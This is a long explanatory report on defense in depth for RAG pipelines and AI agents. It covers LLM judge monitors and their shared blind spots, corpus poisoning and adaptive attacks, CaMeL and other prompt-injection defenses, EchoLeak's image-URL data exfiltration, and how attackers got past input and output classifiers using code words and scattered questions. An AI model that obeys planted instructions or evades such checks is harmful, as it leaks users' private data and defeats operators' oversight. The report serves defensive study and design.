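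Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared failures among five checks on AI agents' actions. The checks were a set of 174 fixed text patterns and four language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 actions that a check should block.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone (%) | Missed by both, if independent (%) | Actually missed by both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
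| Two language-model judges | 10.5 and 10.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4 and 10.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Yang compares pairs by calculating how many independent checks would miss as few actions as each pair does. This number is the logarithm of the pair's joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of its two single miss rates. For the two judges it is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added only about a third of an independent check. The pair with text patterns was equivalent to about two independent checks.

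Using judges from different companies helped little. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 independent checks, depending on whether a referral to a human counted as a miss. When referrals counted as misses, the median correlation between the four main judges' misses was 0.43, about the same as in the invented example.

The judges may miss the same actions because they share blind spots, or because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimates that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method, so the cause remains unsettled.

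The good result for text patterns also has limits. The patterns missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud computing and related tasks, which they had not been written to cover. On a test set from another research team, pairs of text patterns and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the checks, so the results can't show how often an attacker who knows the patterns could find an action that matches none of them and also misleads the judge.

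### Three layers against an adaptive attacker

*TriShieldRAG* tested a layered defense against an attacker who did know how it worked. The defense has three checks:

- When a document enters the collection, the first check scans it for signs of planting.
- After retrieval, the second gives each document a trust score based on its source, its agreement with the other retrieved documents and its similarity to the question. Documents with low scores are dropped.
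- In the third, models from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta each answer the question from the remaining documents. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and holds one more vote.

The main test used 100 NQ questions, the full NQ collection, and the PoisonedRAG study's five planted documents per question. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

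| Questions | Attacker | No defense | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Not adapted to the defense | 79 | 1 |
| NQ | Adaptive | 56 | 62 |
| HotpotQA | Not adapted to the defense | 89 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86 | 85 |

The first of the three checks was responsible for nearly all of the drop from 79% to 1%. It blocked the planted documents for 99 of the 100 questions, so the other two had almost nothing left to catch. When the adaptive attacker got all 500 documents past the first check, the other two failed to make up for it.

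On NQ, the full defense did slightly but consistently worse than no defense across repeated trials. It did not do worse on HotpotQA. These results show that the second and third checks gave no measurable protection against this attack, but not that adding checks generally makes a defense worse.

The defense still had one indirect benefit. On NQ, the adaptive attack succeeded 56% of the time against an undefended system, compared with 79% for the original attack. An attacker who faced no defense would use the original, so the defense reduced the success rate of the best attack tested from 79% to 62%. On HotpotQA, the best attack's success rate fell from 89% to 85%. The adaptive attack was deliberately simple, so a stronger one might remove this benefit.

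The second check failed partly because all the documents planted for a question support the same false answer. Once they make up enough of the retrieved text, they look more consistent than the genuine documents. The researchers had expected this to happen when half the retrieved documents were planted. The measured threshold was 21% on NQ, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions.

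The test gave this check an unrealistic advantage because the planted documents' source labels identified them as poisoned, which lowered their trust scores. Even so, when four of the five retrieved documents were planted, a planted document had the highest trust score for 32% of NQ questions.

### Why three models were no better than one source

The researchers tested the vote among the three models by bypassing the first check and fixing how many of the five retrieved documents were planted. The table gives the results for NQ. Agreement runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the number of questions, out of 100, for which the system discarded a genuine document after a disagreement.

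| Planted documents | Attack success rate (%) | Average agreement | Questions with a genuine document discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99 | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when every document was planted, and in those cases their answer was almost always wrong. They came from three companies and had different training, but they all read the same documents. If three colleagues read the same forged leave policy, all three will report the same wrong number of vacation days, and asking a fourth won't help.

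A vote of this kind can correct one model's misreading of the documents, but not a falsehood in the documents themselves. It can also overrule the most careful model. On several questions, the two smaller models outvoted Claude when it had given the right answer or pointed out that the documents conflicted.

The paper attributes the slightly worse result on NQ to the second vote. It argues that the genuine documents have the lowest trust scores by then, so the system discards them and votes on what remains. The counts in the table don't fit this explanation well, because the system discarded no genuine documents when three or more documents were planted. It discarded genuine documents mostly when there was no attack, because the models phrased the same fact differently and the system treated this as disagreement.

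### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense, RobustRAG, that separates the documents instead of adding models. One model answers the question from each passage on its own, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of the individual answers. RobustRAG then combines them.

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages about carrying over vacation days, and at most one is planted. The other nine yield six answers of five days, two of ten days and one "I don't know." The planted passage can add a vote for ten days, but five days still wins six to three. The result is guaranteed whenever the leading answer is ahead among the genuine passages by more votes than there are planted passages. If the genuine answers had split five to four, one planted vote could have forced a tie.

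Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG counts how many of them contain each keyword. The model then writes a final answer from the frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next word when it reads the passages separately.

Xiang and colleagues tested this with one planted passage among ten. They proved that the answer would stay correct for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, depending on the model, version and dataset. These figures hold whatever the planted passage says, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defense. Two existing kinds of attack succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% against ordinary RAG. Without an attack, accuracy usually changed little and fell by at most 7 percentage points. The system took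 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer.

The guarantee holds only if a limited number of planted passages reach the generator and useful genuine passages outnumber them. When five of the ten passages were planted, the share of guaranteed answers fell to zero. The guarantee would therefore be lost if the retriever returned all five PoisonedRAG texts among its ten results.

The guarantee is also a test result that an operator can't compute for a new question, because computing it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. The tests covered only questions that a single passage can answer, and they used small or older models, such as Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5.

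A second layer could help meet the condition that the first depends on. For example, a limit on passages per contributor would help keep genuine passages in the majority. Xiang and colleagues also suggest combining their method with a defense during retrieval.

### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

Evaluations of a defense usually count the attacks it stops, which misses any wrong answers the defense itself may cause. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) proposes a test to find them, Aligned RAG Evaluation. The test saves four answers to each question, keeping the question, the attacker's chosen answer and the model the same throughout.

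| Retrieved passages | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean collection | Normal behavior | Side effects when there is no attack |
| From the collection with planted passages | Effect of the attack | Attacks prevented or introduced |

One test of this used 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one planted passage. One defense was an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then resolves conflicts between the remaining ones and the model's own knowledge. It prevented the attacker's answer for 20 questions but introduced it for 20 others, so the number of questions with the attacker's answer stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would suggest that the defense stopped a third of them.

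On HotpotQA, a component adapted from RobustRAG prevented 15 failures and introduced 15 others. On NQ, it reduced total failures from 64 to 42. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, which may explain why answering from each passage separately worked less well there. The tests used adapted components, so the results don't necessarily apply to the original systems.

The counts also depend on how a successful attack is defined. These results counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's chosen text anywhere, even in a sentence that rejected it. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of answers that TrustRAG had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 attacks that TrustRAG appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 that it appeared to introduce. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

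GPT-4o mini then judged whether each answer actually endorsed the attacker's claim. The table compares the two ways of scoring the same answers to 100 NQ questions, again with one planted passage per question.

| Defense | Contains the attacker's answer | Judged to endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| TrustRAG, adapted | 46 | 7 |
| RobustRAG component | 42 | 20 |
| Instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |

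The RobustRAG component looks slightly better than TrustRAG on the first measure and much worse on the second. The second measure is closer to what matters to a user, but the judge often gave no clear verdict. In a check of 95 answers, it gave one on 69 and agreed with human reviewers on 64 of those.

TrustRAG may also achieve its low endorsement rate by giving fewer useful answers. When there was no attack, the judge couldn't tell whether TrustRAG's answers were correct for 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions and 139 of 200 NQ questions. A vague answer can avoid endorsing a false claim without helping the user.

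The instruction to be cautious made the model endorse the attacker's answer more often on both datasets. On HotpotQA, the number of endorsements rose from 35 to 61. A developer who adds a warning to the prompt as an extra layer therefore can't assume it is harmless.

### A weakness that several checks share

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that stop the system from answering when the similarity scores of the retrieved passages look unusual. They set the threshold so that about 1% of clean queries would trigger an alarm. On HotpotQA, a detector based on gaps between the scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage, but none of 96 with five. On NQ, it caught 32 of 64 with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five.

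This is probably because one planted passage stands out from four genuine ones, whereas five planted passages resemble one another. A developer who tested this detector only with single planted passages would have thought it almost perfect on HotpotQA.

Several of the other defenses have the same weakness. *TriShieldRAG* gives documents a higher trust score when they agree, and the models that vote all read those same documents. RobustRAG works only if most passages are genuine. If most of the passages the retriever returns are planted, all of these checks can fail together, even if each works well against a single planted passage. These joint failures are a real example of the shared 10% in the arithmetic, except that an attacker who can plant enough documents can control how large that share is.

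### When another check adds protection

Another check adds protection to the extent that it stops attacks the existing checks miss, and its own miss rate is a poor guide to this. In Yang's tests, adding text patterns for cloud computing reduced the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns stopped nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Adding the original pattern layer to three judges stopped 17 to 28 more harmful actions, depending on which three judges were used. Adding a fourth judge stopped 0 to 13 more.

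In these figures, a referral to a human reviewer counts as a miss. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate was 9.8%, but it would be 1.4% if referrals counted as catches. A check that refers doubtful cases to people adds little if nobody has time to review them.

Checks are more likely to miss different attacks if they use different information. A second classifier that reads the text would probably add little protection against a forged leave policy, because a convincing forgery could fool both classifiers. Checking the approval records would add more. If someone altered the approved file itself, RobustRAG might still give the right answer, provided enough other files stated the correct number of days.

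A check's position also affects what it can stop. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2026) found that a guard that reads text and a retriever that compares vectors can treat the same query differently. A guard on the query therefore doesn't replace a check on the retrieved documents.

Before adding a check, a developer can test it on attacks that already get through the pipeline and count how many the new check stops. The test should include attackers who know about the new check and should vary the number of planted documents. It should also include harmless queries, to reveal false alarms and any useful evidence the check removes. If the new check stops few attacks that the others miss, making an existing check harder to bypass may be a better use of the effort.

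## Is one enforced checkpoint better, and where should it stand?

One enforced checkpoint usually protects better than several partial checks for access to documents and for an agent's actions, because a short program can apply an exact rule, such as who may read a file. Nobody can write an exact rule that separates every bomb-making guide from every chemistry lesson, so a checkpoint for harmful content has to be a classifier, which makes mistakes. Most pipelines therefore need a separate checkpoint for each kind of harm, placed where the information needed for the decision is available.

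### What the classical designs required

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although any of them might try to break into it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's conclusion that adding safeguards to existing systems one at a time would not work. The panel recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the current user may do.

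The mechanism must be impossible to tamper with, always run, and be small enough to test completely. Anderson gave the example of a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. The hardware suspended this check whenever the operating system was working on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

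A permission filter on a search index can come close to meeting all three requirements. A guard classifier can meet the first two but not the third, because nobody can test a language model on every possible text. The hours that skilled attackers spend trying to break a classifier are still useful evidence of how much effort an attack takes, though they don't show that no attack exists. Anderson also warned that when hired attackers fail to break in, the owner learns only that the system's security is unknown, but that standard is too strict for a classifier.

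In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, several of which favor a single checkpoint:

- *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. The system must reliably identify the source of each request, and it must update any stored permissions when the originals change.
- *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small. In normal use, people rarely try forbidden paths, so mistakes that open one go unnoticed.
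- *Fail-safe defaults* means listing what to allow instead of what to block. A mistake in a list of permissions usually locks someone out, and she complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in, and nobody may notice.

The first principle exposes a weakness in search indexes that keep their own copy of each file's permissions. If an employee leaves the payroll department at noon and the index updates at midnight, she can search the salary files for another 12 hours. The third principle counts against guard classifiers because they let through whatever they fail to recognize.

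Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for a second check. Their principle of *separation of privilege* requires two keys to open a lock, held by different people or programs, so that a single deception isn't enough. Two classifiers that read the same forged document don't meet this condition. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that builders who look only at their protection mechanisms, especially the unbreakable ones, can come to trust the rest of the system too much.

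### The case for checking at the end

These principles do not specify where in a pipeline the check belongs. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argued for placing a function at the end, in the application that has the information needed to check the result. Their main example is a program that copies a file between computers. The disk, memory, software or network can each damage the file, so a perfectly reliable network removes only one of these risks. The program therefore has to compare checksums of the finished copy and the original, and retry if they differ. Once it does this, extra network reliability only reduces the number of retries.

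"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which programmers relied on the network to deliver files intact instead of checking them on arrival. The network checked data on each trip between gateway computers, but not while the data was inside a gateway. One gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and gradually corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand. A builder who leaves out the final check because the embedding model has had safety training would make a similar mistake.

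Earlier checks that improve performance are compatible with the argument. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives intact only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a file of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. Repair inside the network then saves many retries, even if it is imperfect. Saltzer and colleagues identified two drawbacks of such low-level functions. They burden every application, including those that don't need them, and the lower level may lack information that the application has. Both objections apply to a safety-trained embedding model, which would get in a content moderator's way and has no information about who is asking.

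The comparison with file copying has limits. A copying program can check the copy against the original and can always try again, but a pipeline has no original to compare a harmful answer with, and it can't take back an email. If the final check misses 5% of harmful answers, adding an earlier check that independently stops half of them means only 2.5% get through, which improves safety as well as performance. The end-to-end argument is therefore strongest where the final check is exact.

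It also allows a lower-level check that serves a different purpose. Saltzer and colleagues accepted automatic encryption of all network traffic as "one more firewall" against programs that leak data, even though each application must still verify its own users.

### A checkpoint at the output

The best-documented checkpoint for content is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen for content that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that this system needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

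Because the output classifier was not given the question, attackers got past it by having the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. They got past the input classifier by scattering a question through a computer program and telling the model to reassemble it. Such tricks can also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

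The newer classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. To save computation, the production version first uses a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

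| Design | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The large saving in computation makes it practical to check every exchange. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests, because the paper's own reimplementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. These rates also include correct refusals, so the false refusal rates must be lower. At 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500.

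The last three designs had two, five and one serious vulnerabilities, too few to rank them by security. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no one in the bounty program found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final version. But experts outside the program had found such methods for the previous version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In the two-stage design, the probe is also part of the checkpoint. About 94.5% of the traffic never reaches the second classifier, so if the probe misses a harmful exchange, nothing else in the system catches it. Anderson's rule was that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. By that rule, the probe needs as much testing as the second classifier, even though it uses less compute.

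In a RAG product, protection also depends on what the developer sends to the classifier. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for building AI applications, has stated that Bedrock's guardrails apply to the user's input and the generated response, but not to the references retrieved from a knowledge base. If the application shows those references next to the answer, the user can read passages that the guardrails haven't checked. A developer who wants the references checked has to check them separately.

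### A checkpoint at the action

When an agent can send messages or change files, a program can check each action before it happens. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this by separating the user's instructions from everything the agent reads later. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models with different privileges.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to book Friday off and email her manager a summary of the meetings she will miss. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

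1. A *privileged model* reads her request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program. The program reads Friday's calendar, summarizes the meetings, books the day off and sends one email to the manager.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the calendar entries as a variable, and the privileged model never reads them.
3. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the entries and writes the summary.
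4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the operator's policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorized to read it.

If a stranger's invitation contains an instruction to send him the user's files, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the program still has no step that sends files. The model router described earlier had to decide before the agent opened the invitation. CaMeL also fixes its plan before that point, but it checks each action when the agent attempts it.

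*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in the protection that plans of this kind provide. The invitation can't add an action, but it can change the content of a planned one. The manager might get a summary that says the employee has resigned. A policy on recipients wouldn't stop this, because the manager is allowed to get the email.

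### What CaMeL prevents, and what it costs

In the most recent test, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent gives tasks to several others. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
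| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Two older models account for almost all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show how much CaMeL would protect it. The researchers caution against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have succeeded against every leading model included. CaMeL's advantage is that it doesn't rely on the model to recognize an attack. The CaMeL tests used no data policies, so they measured only whether attackers could add actions, not whether they could misuse planned ones.

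*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for tool results it hasn't read. To make this workable, the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format.

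The few attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL in each agent all worked the same way. In a demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the attacker had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user, so it also sent the email.

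CaMeL protected all three agents, but the text lost its "untrusted" label when it passed from one agent to the next. This is a failure of complete mediation, since the third agent could no longer identify the source of the instruction. The extended version sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped the remaining successful attacks but lowered average task success by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

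### Simpler patterns for agents

Some products don't need the full CaMeL design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six agent designs that follow this principle, each of which gives up some flexibility.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible, or what it gives up |
|---|---|---|
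| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The agent can't use what it finds to decide what to do next |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Outside text can change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can cause a wrong answer about itself |
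| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Outside text can change the values that the plan uses |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Outside text can change the content of a planned email |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before it writes the reply | The request can still influence the first step, such as a database search |

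Map-reduce suits a pipeline that reads many documents. If an assistant is asked to find this month's invoices and email them to accounting, a separate model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause that model to include it wrongly, but it can't cause the assistant to send other files. RobustRAG similarly answers from each passage separately.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They think detection filters make attacks harder but can't rule them out. They also warn against relying too heavily on human approval, because tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

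None of these patterns checks whether the user's own request is harmful. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user asks for a bomb-making guide and the tools can find one, the plan will deliver it.

### A checkpoint at data access

Permission-aware retrieval limits which documents a search may return to a particular user. This filter can run before or after the similarity search, and the results differ.

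Suppose an employee may read 10% of the company's files, and the retriever returns the five files closest to her question. If permissions are unrelated to similarity, filtering after the search leaves her with an average of 0.5 files, and with none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Filtering before the search gives her the five closest files she may read. A system that filters afterward can fetch more candidates to compensate, but the number it needs varies from user to user.

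A late filter can also reveal information. If a search for "Denver layoffs" returns two results instead of the usual five, the person searching may guess that the company has hidden three. The later the filter runs, the more components handle the forbidden text. If the filter comes after the reranker, the reranker has already processed the salary files, possibly on another company's servers.

Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a strict form of early filtering. Their system encrypts each user's private documents and their vectors. When a query arrives, the system verifies the user's identity, decrypts her documents and adds them to a public collection before the retriever compares vectors. Someone who fails the identity check can search only the public documents, so they can't retrieve a private one however they word the question.

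The proof covers an attacker who obtains the stored data, and it assumes that special hardware protects the keys while the system runs. It doesn't cover what the generator does with documents it has legitimately received. The design also gives each user a private collection, which doesn't fit a payroll folder that several people share. The system decrypts all of a user's documents before a search, so large collections could make it slow.

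An instruction in the prompt can't replace the filter. A company could give the generator every relevant file and tell it not to discuss salaries with anyone outside payroll. The salary file would then be in the prompt, and it would stay secret only if the model obeyed every time, including when a user rewords the question or a planted document contains an instruction to ignore the rule. Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that aligning the model and detecting planted instructions can reduce harmful behavior but can't by themselves prevent the extraction of private knowledge.

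Read permissions don't control who may add files to a collection. Xu and colleagues reviewed 64 attack papers and 56 defense papers. In 42 of the attack papers, the attack begins by planting material in the collection, but only 4 of the defense papers describe defenses that act mainly at that stage. A company that wants to stop someone from planting a forged leave policy also needs a rule on who may add or change policy documents.

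### Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows how data can leak even when the permission filter works. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. She wouldn't have to click anything. When she later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email along with her own confidential files, follow the instructions and put private data into the address of an image. Her browser would then send the data to the attacker by loading the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

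Copilot had permission to read both the files and the email because they were in her account. Microsoft also had a classifier for planted instructions, but the researchers got past it by writing the email as if it were addressed to a person. An exact rule let images load only from approved addresses, but the list was too broad, and the researchers routed the image request through Microsoft services on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their principle to such links as well as to tool calls, so a checkpoint for actions has to cover anything that can send data out, including approved services that pass requests on.

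News outlets reported a second fault in February 2026. Copilot had been summarizing emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels that should have excluded them. Microsoft blamed a code error and said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. The rule was sound, but it didn't always run on those two folders, so it failed Anderson's second requirement.

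This is also the strongest objection to relying on one checkpoint. If it fails and nothing stands behind it, the protection is gone.

### What each checkpoint can't detect

The table compares the three places for five kinds of harm.

| Harm | Content check at the output | Check on actions | Permission filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a bomb-making guide | Often detects it | No, if the product only writes text | Only if the user may not read the file |
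| A forged leave policy changes the answer | No, the answer looks normal | No | No, this takes a rule on who may add files |
| A planted instruction tells the agent to send files | Only if the output shows signs of it | Yes | No |
| A salary file reaches someone outside payroll | No, unless it receives her identity and the rules | Only if the system sends the file through a tool | Yes |
| A search page with no generator shows harmful passages | Only if it reads the search results | No | Only if the user may not read them |

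The last row matters for products that return a list of results, such as a company's document search or an image library. No model writes an answer, so a classifier that checks generated answers has nothing to check. The permission filter works as before. The list is the final output, so the checkpoint for harmful content has to run after ranking and before the results are displayed.

A check at that point should read the query along with each result. Nawal and colleagues found that a guard classifier recognizes many more harmful pages when it is also given the request. A retriever that supplies another program raises the same problem, because the program may act on the results before anyone looks at them.

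### One rule for each harm, with other checks around it

The two designs can be combined. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL as defense in depth, although a single interpreter makes the final decision on each action. The important choice is which component has the authority to decide. For each harm that an exact rule can cover, one component should enforce the rule, and classifiers and ranking methods can work alongside it but should not be able to overrule it.

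In the employee's assistant, a filter would remove files she may not read before the search starts. A second rule would let only the personnel office add or change leave policies. An interpreter would allow only the tool calls in the plan, and only to recipients that company policy permits. In addition, a reranker could rank old or doubtful documents lower, and a guard classifier could read the text of outgoing emails. The classifier might catch the false resignation, which the interpreter would let through.

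A developer can test this arrangement by switching off all the statistical checks. The answers may get worse and more harmful text may get through, but she still shouldn't be able to read a salary file, and a stranger's invitation shouldn't be able to add an email. If an unapproved leave policy reaches the generator once the reranker stops using trust scores, the company had no enforced rule about policy documents and was relying on a ranking that usually pushed forgeries down.

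For harmful content, the checkpoint is itself a statistical classifier at the output. Earlier checks are worth more here because they can stop some of what the classifier misses, as long as they don't miss the same things. A safety-trained embedding model would fit this role best, since it could reduce the number of harmful passages that reach the generator, while the classifier would still check every answer.

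Even an exact rule needs regular testing to confirm that it runs everywhere. A company could put a harmless marked file in every folder the assistant searches, bar the assistant from reading it, and raise an alarm if the file's text ever reaches the generator. Such a file in the Drafts folder might have revealed the Copilot fault early.

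## Who should supply the safeguard, the component's maker or the system's builder?

The builder should supply most of the safeguards, because only the builder knows who the users are, what they may read and what the system does with the search results. The maker of an embedding model or reranker is better placed to test it for known weaknesses and publish the results, which would help every builder who uses the component. EU law probably doesn't require makers to do this.

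### Safety as a property of the whole system

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. The manufacturer had reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20. Errors in that software had hurt nobody on the Therac-20, because that machine also had hardware that blocked dangerous settings. An engineer could not have judged whether the software was safe without knowing which machine it would control.

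Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who investigated these accidents, later wrote in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). She also told the trade magazine *Control* that more and more accidents happen "even though nothing failed", because of how the parts interact.

RAG has produced the same pattern. In tests by An and colleagues, Llama-3-8B and most of the documents were safe on their own, but combining them produced unsafe answers that separate tests would have missed.

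Leveson's method works backward from the harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how it defines the losses to prevent, then models who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators. For the company assistant, one loss would be a colleague outside payroll reading the salary file. An analyst would look for decisions that could lead to it, such as a search service returning the file to someone who left payroll that morning. The remedy is to require the service to check current permissions at every search and to keep a log that would reveal a breach. This adds no requirement for the embedding model, which has no permissions to check.

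In another case, the same analysis could put a requirement on a component. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the example of a car's brakes and its self-driving software, which together must stop the car within a set distance. The brake manufacturer can measure braking force, but only the carmaker knows how heavy the car is and how late the software will brake. Under Leveson's claim, makers still have to test their parts, but a good test result for a part can't establish that the product is safe. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, it is still an open question whether her method works as well for AI as it has in other fields.

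### What a model isn't told

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. One of their examples is a phishing email, which may just ask the recipient to open a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

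An embedding model has even less context, since it usually receives the text without the conversation or the operator's instructions. It can't distinguish a cleaner who wants to store her products safely from a man who wants to make toxic gas.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, and their main example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also accept that developers may reasonably block all nude images, because wrongly refusing a nude image does much less harm than wrongly refusing an email. By the same reasoning, a maker could offer children's libraries and schools an image encoder that avoids nudity, even though the encoder can't tell an art history lesson from pornography.

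Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as planted instructions. Corpus poisoning is a similar case. A reranker that promotes any product whose description contains a command has that weakness in every shop that uses it, and the maker can find the weakness without knowing the customers.

### One fix for thousands of products

The best argument for putting the duty on makers is that many builders will add no safeguards. A small company that adds document search to its website may never test it with a harmful query. If the maker of a popular embedding model reduces harmful retrieval, every product built on the model benefits, including those whose builders did no testing. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards make sense at the model level and others at the system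 level, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgment.

Whether the maker's fix or builders' checks would stop more harmful results depends on how well each works and how many builders add a check. The closest published example of a maker's fix for text, *LLM2Vec-Gen*, reduced harmful retrieval by about 17% in the largest model. Suppose a builder's check would stop 80% of harmful results, and all products receive equal numbers of harmful queries. If 10% of builders added the check, it would stop 8% of harmful results overall, less than half of what the maker's fix would stop. If more than about 21% of builders added it, it would stop more than the maker's fix.

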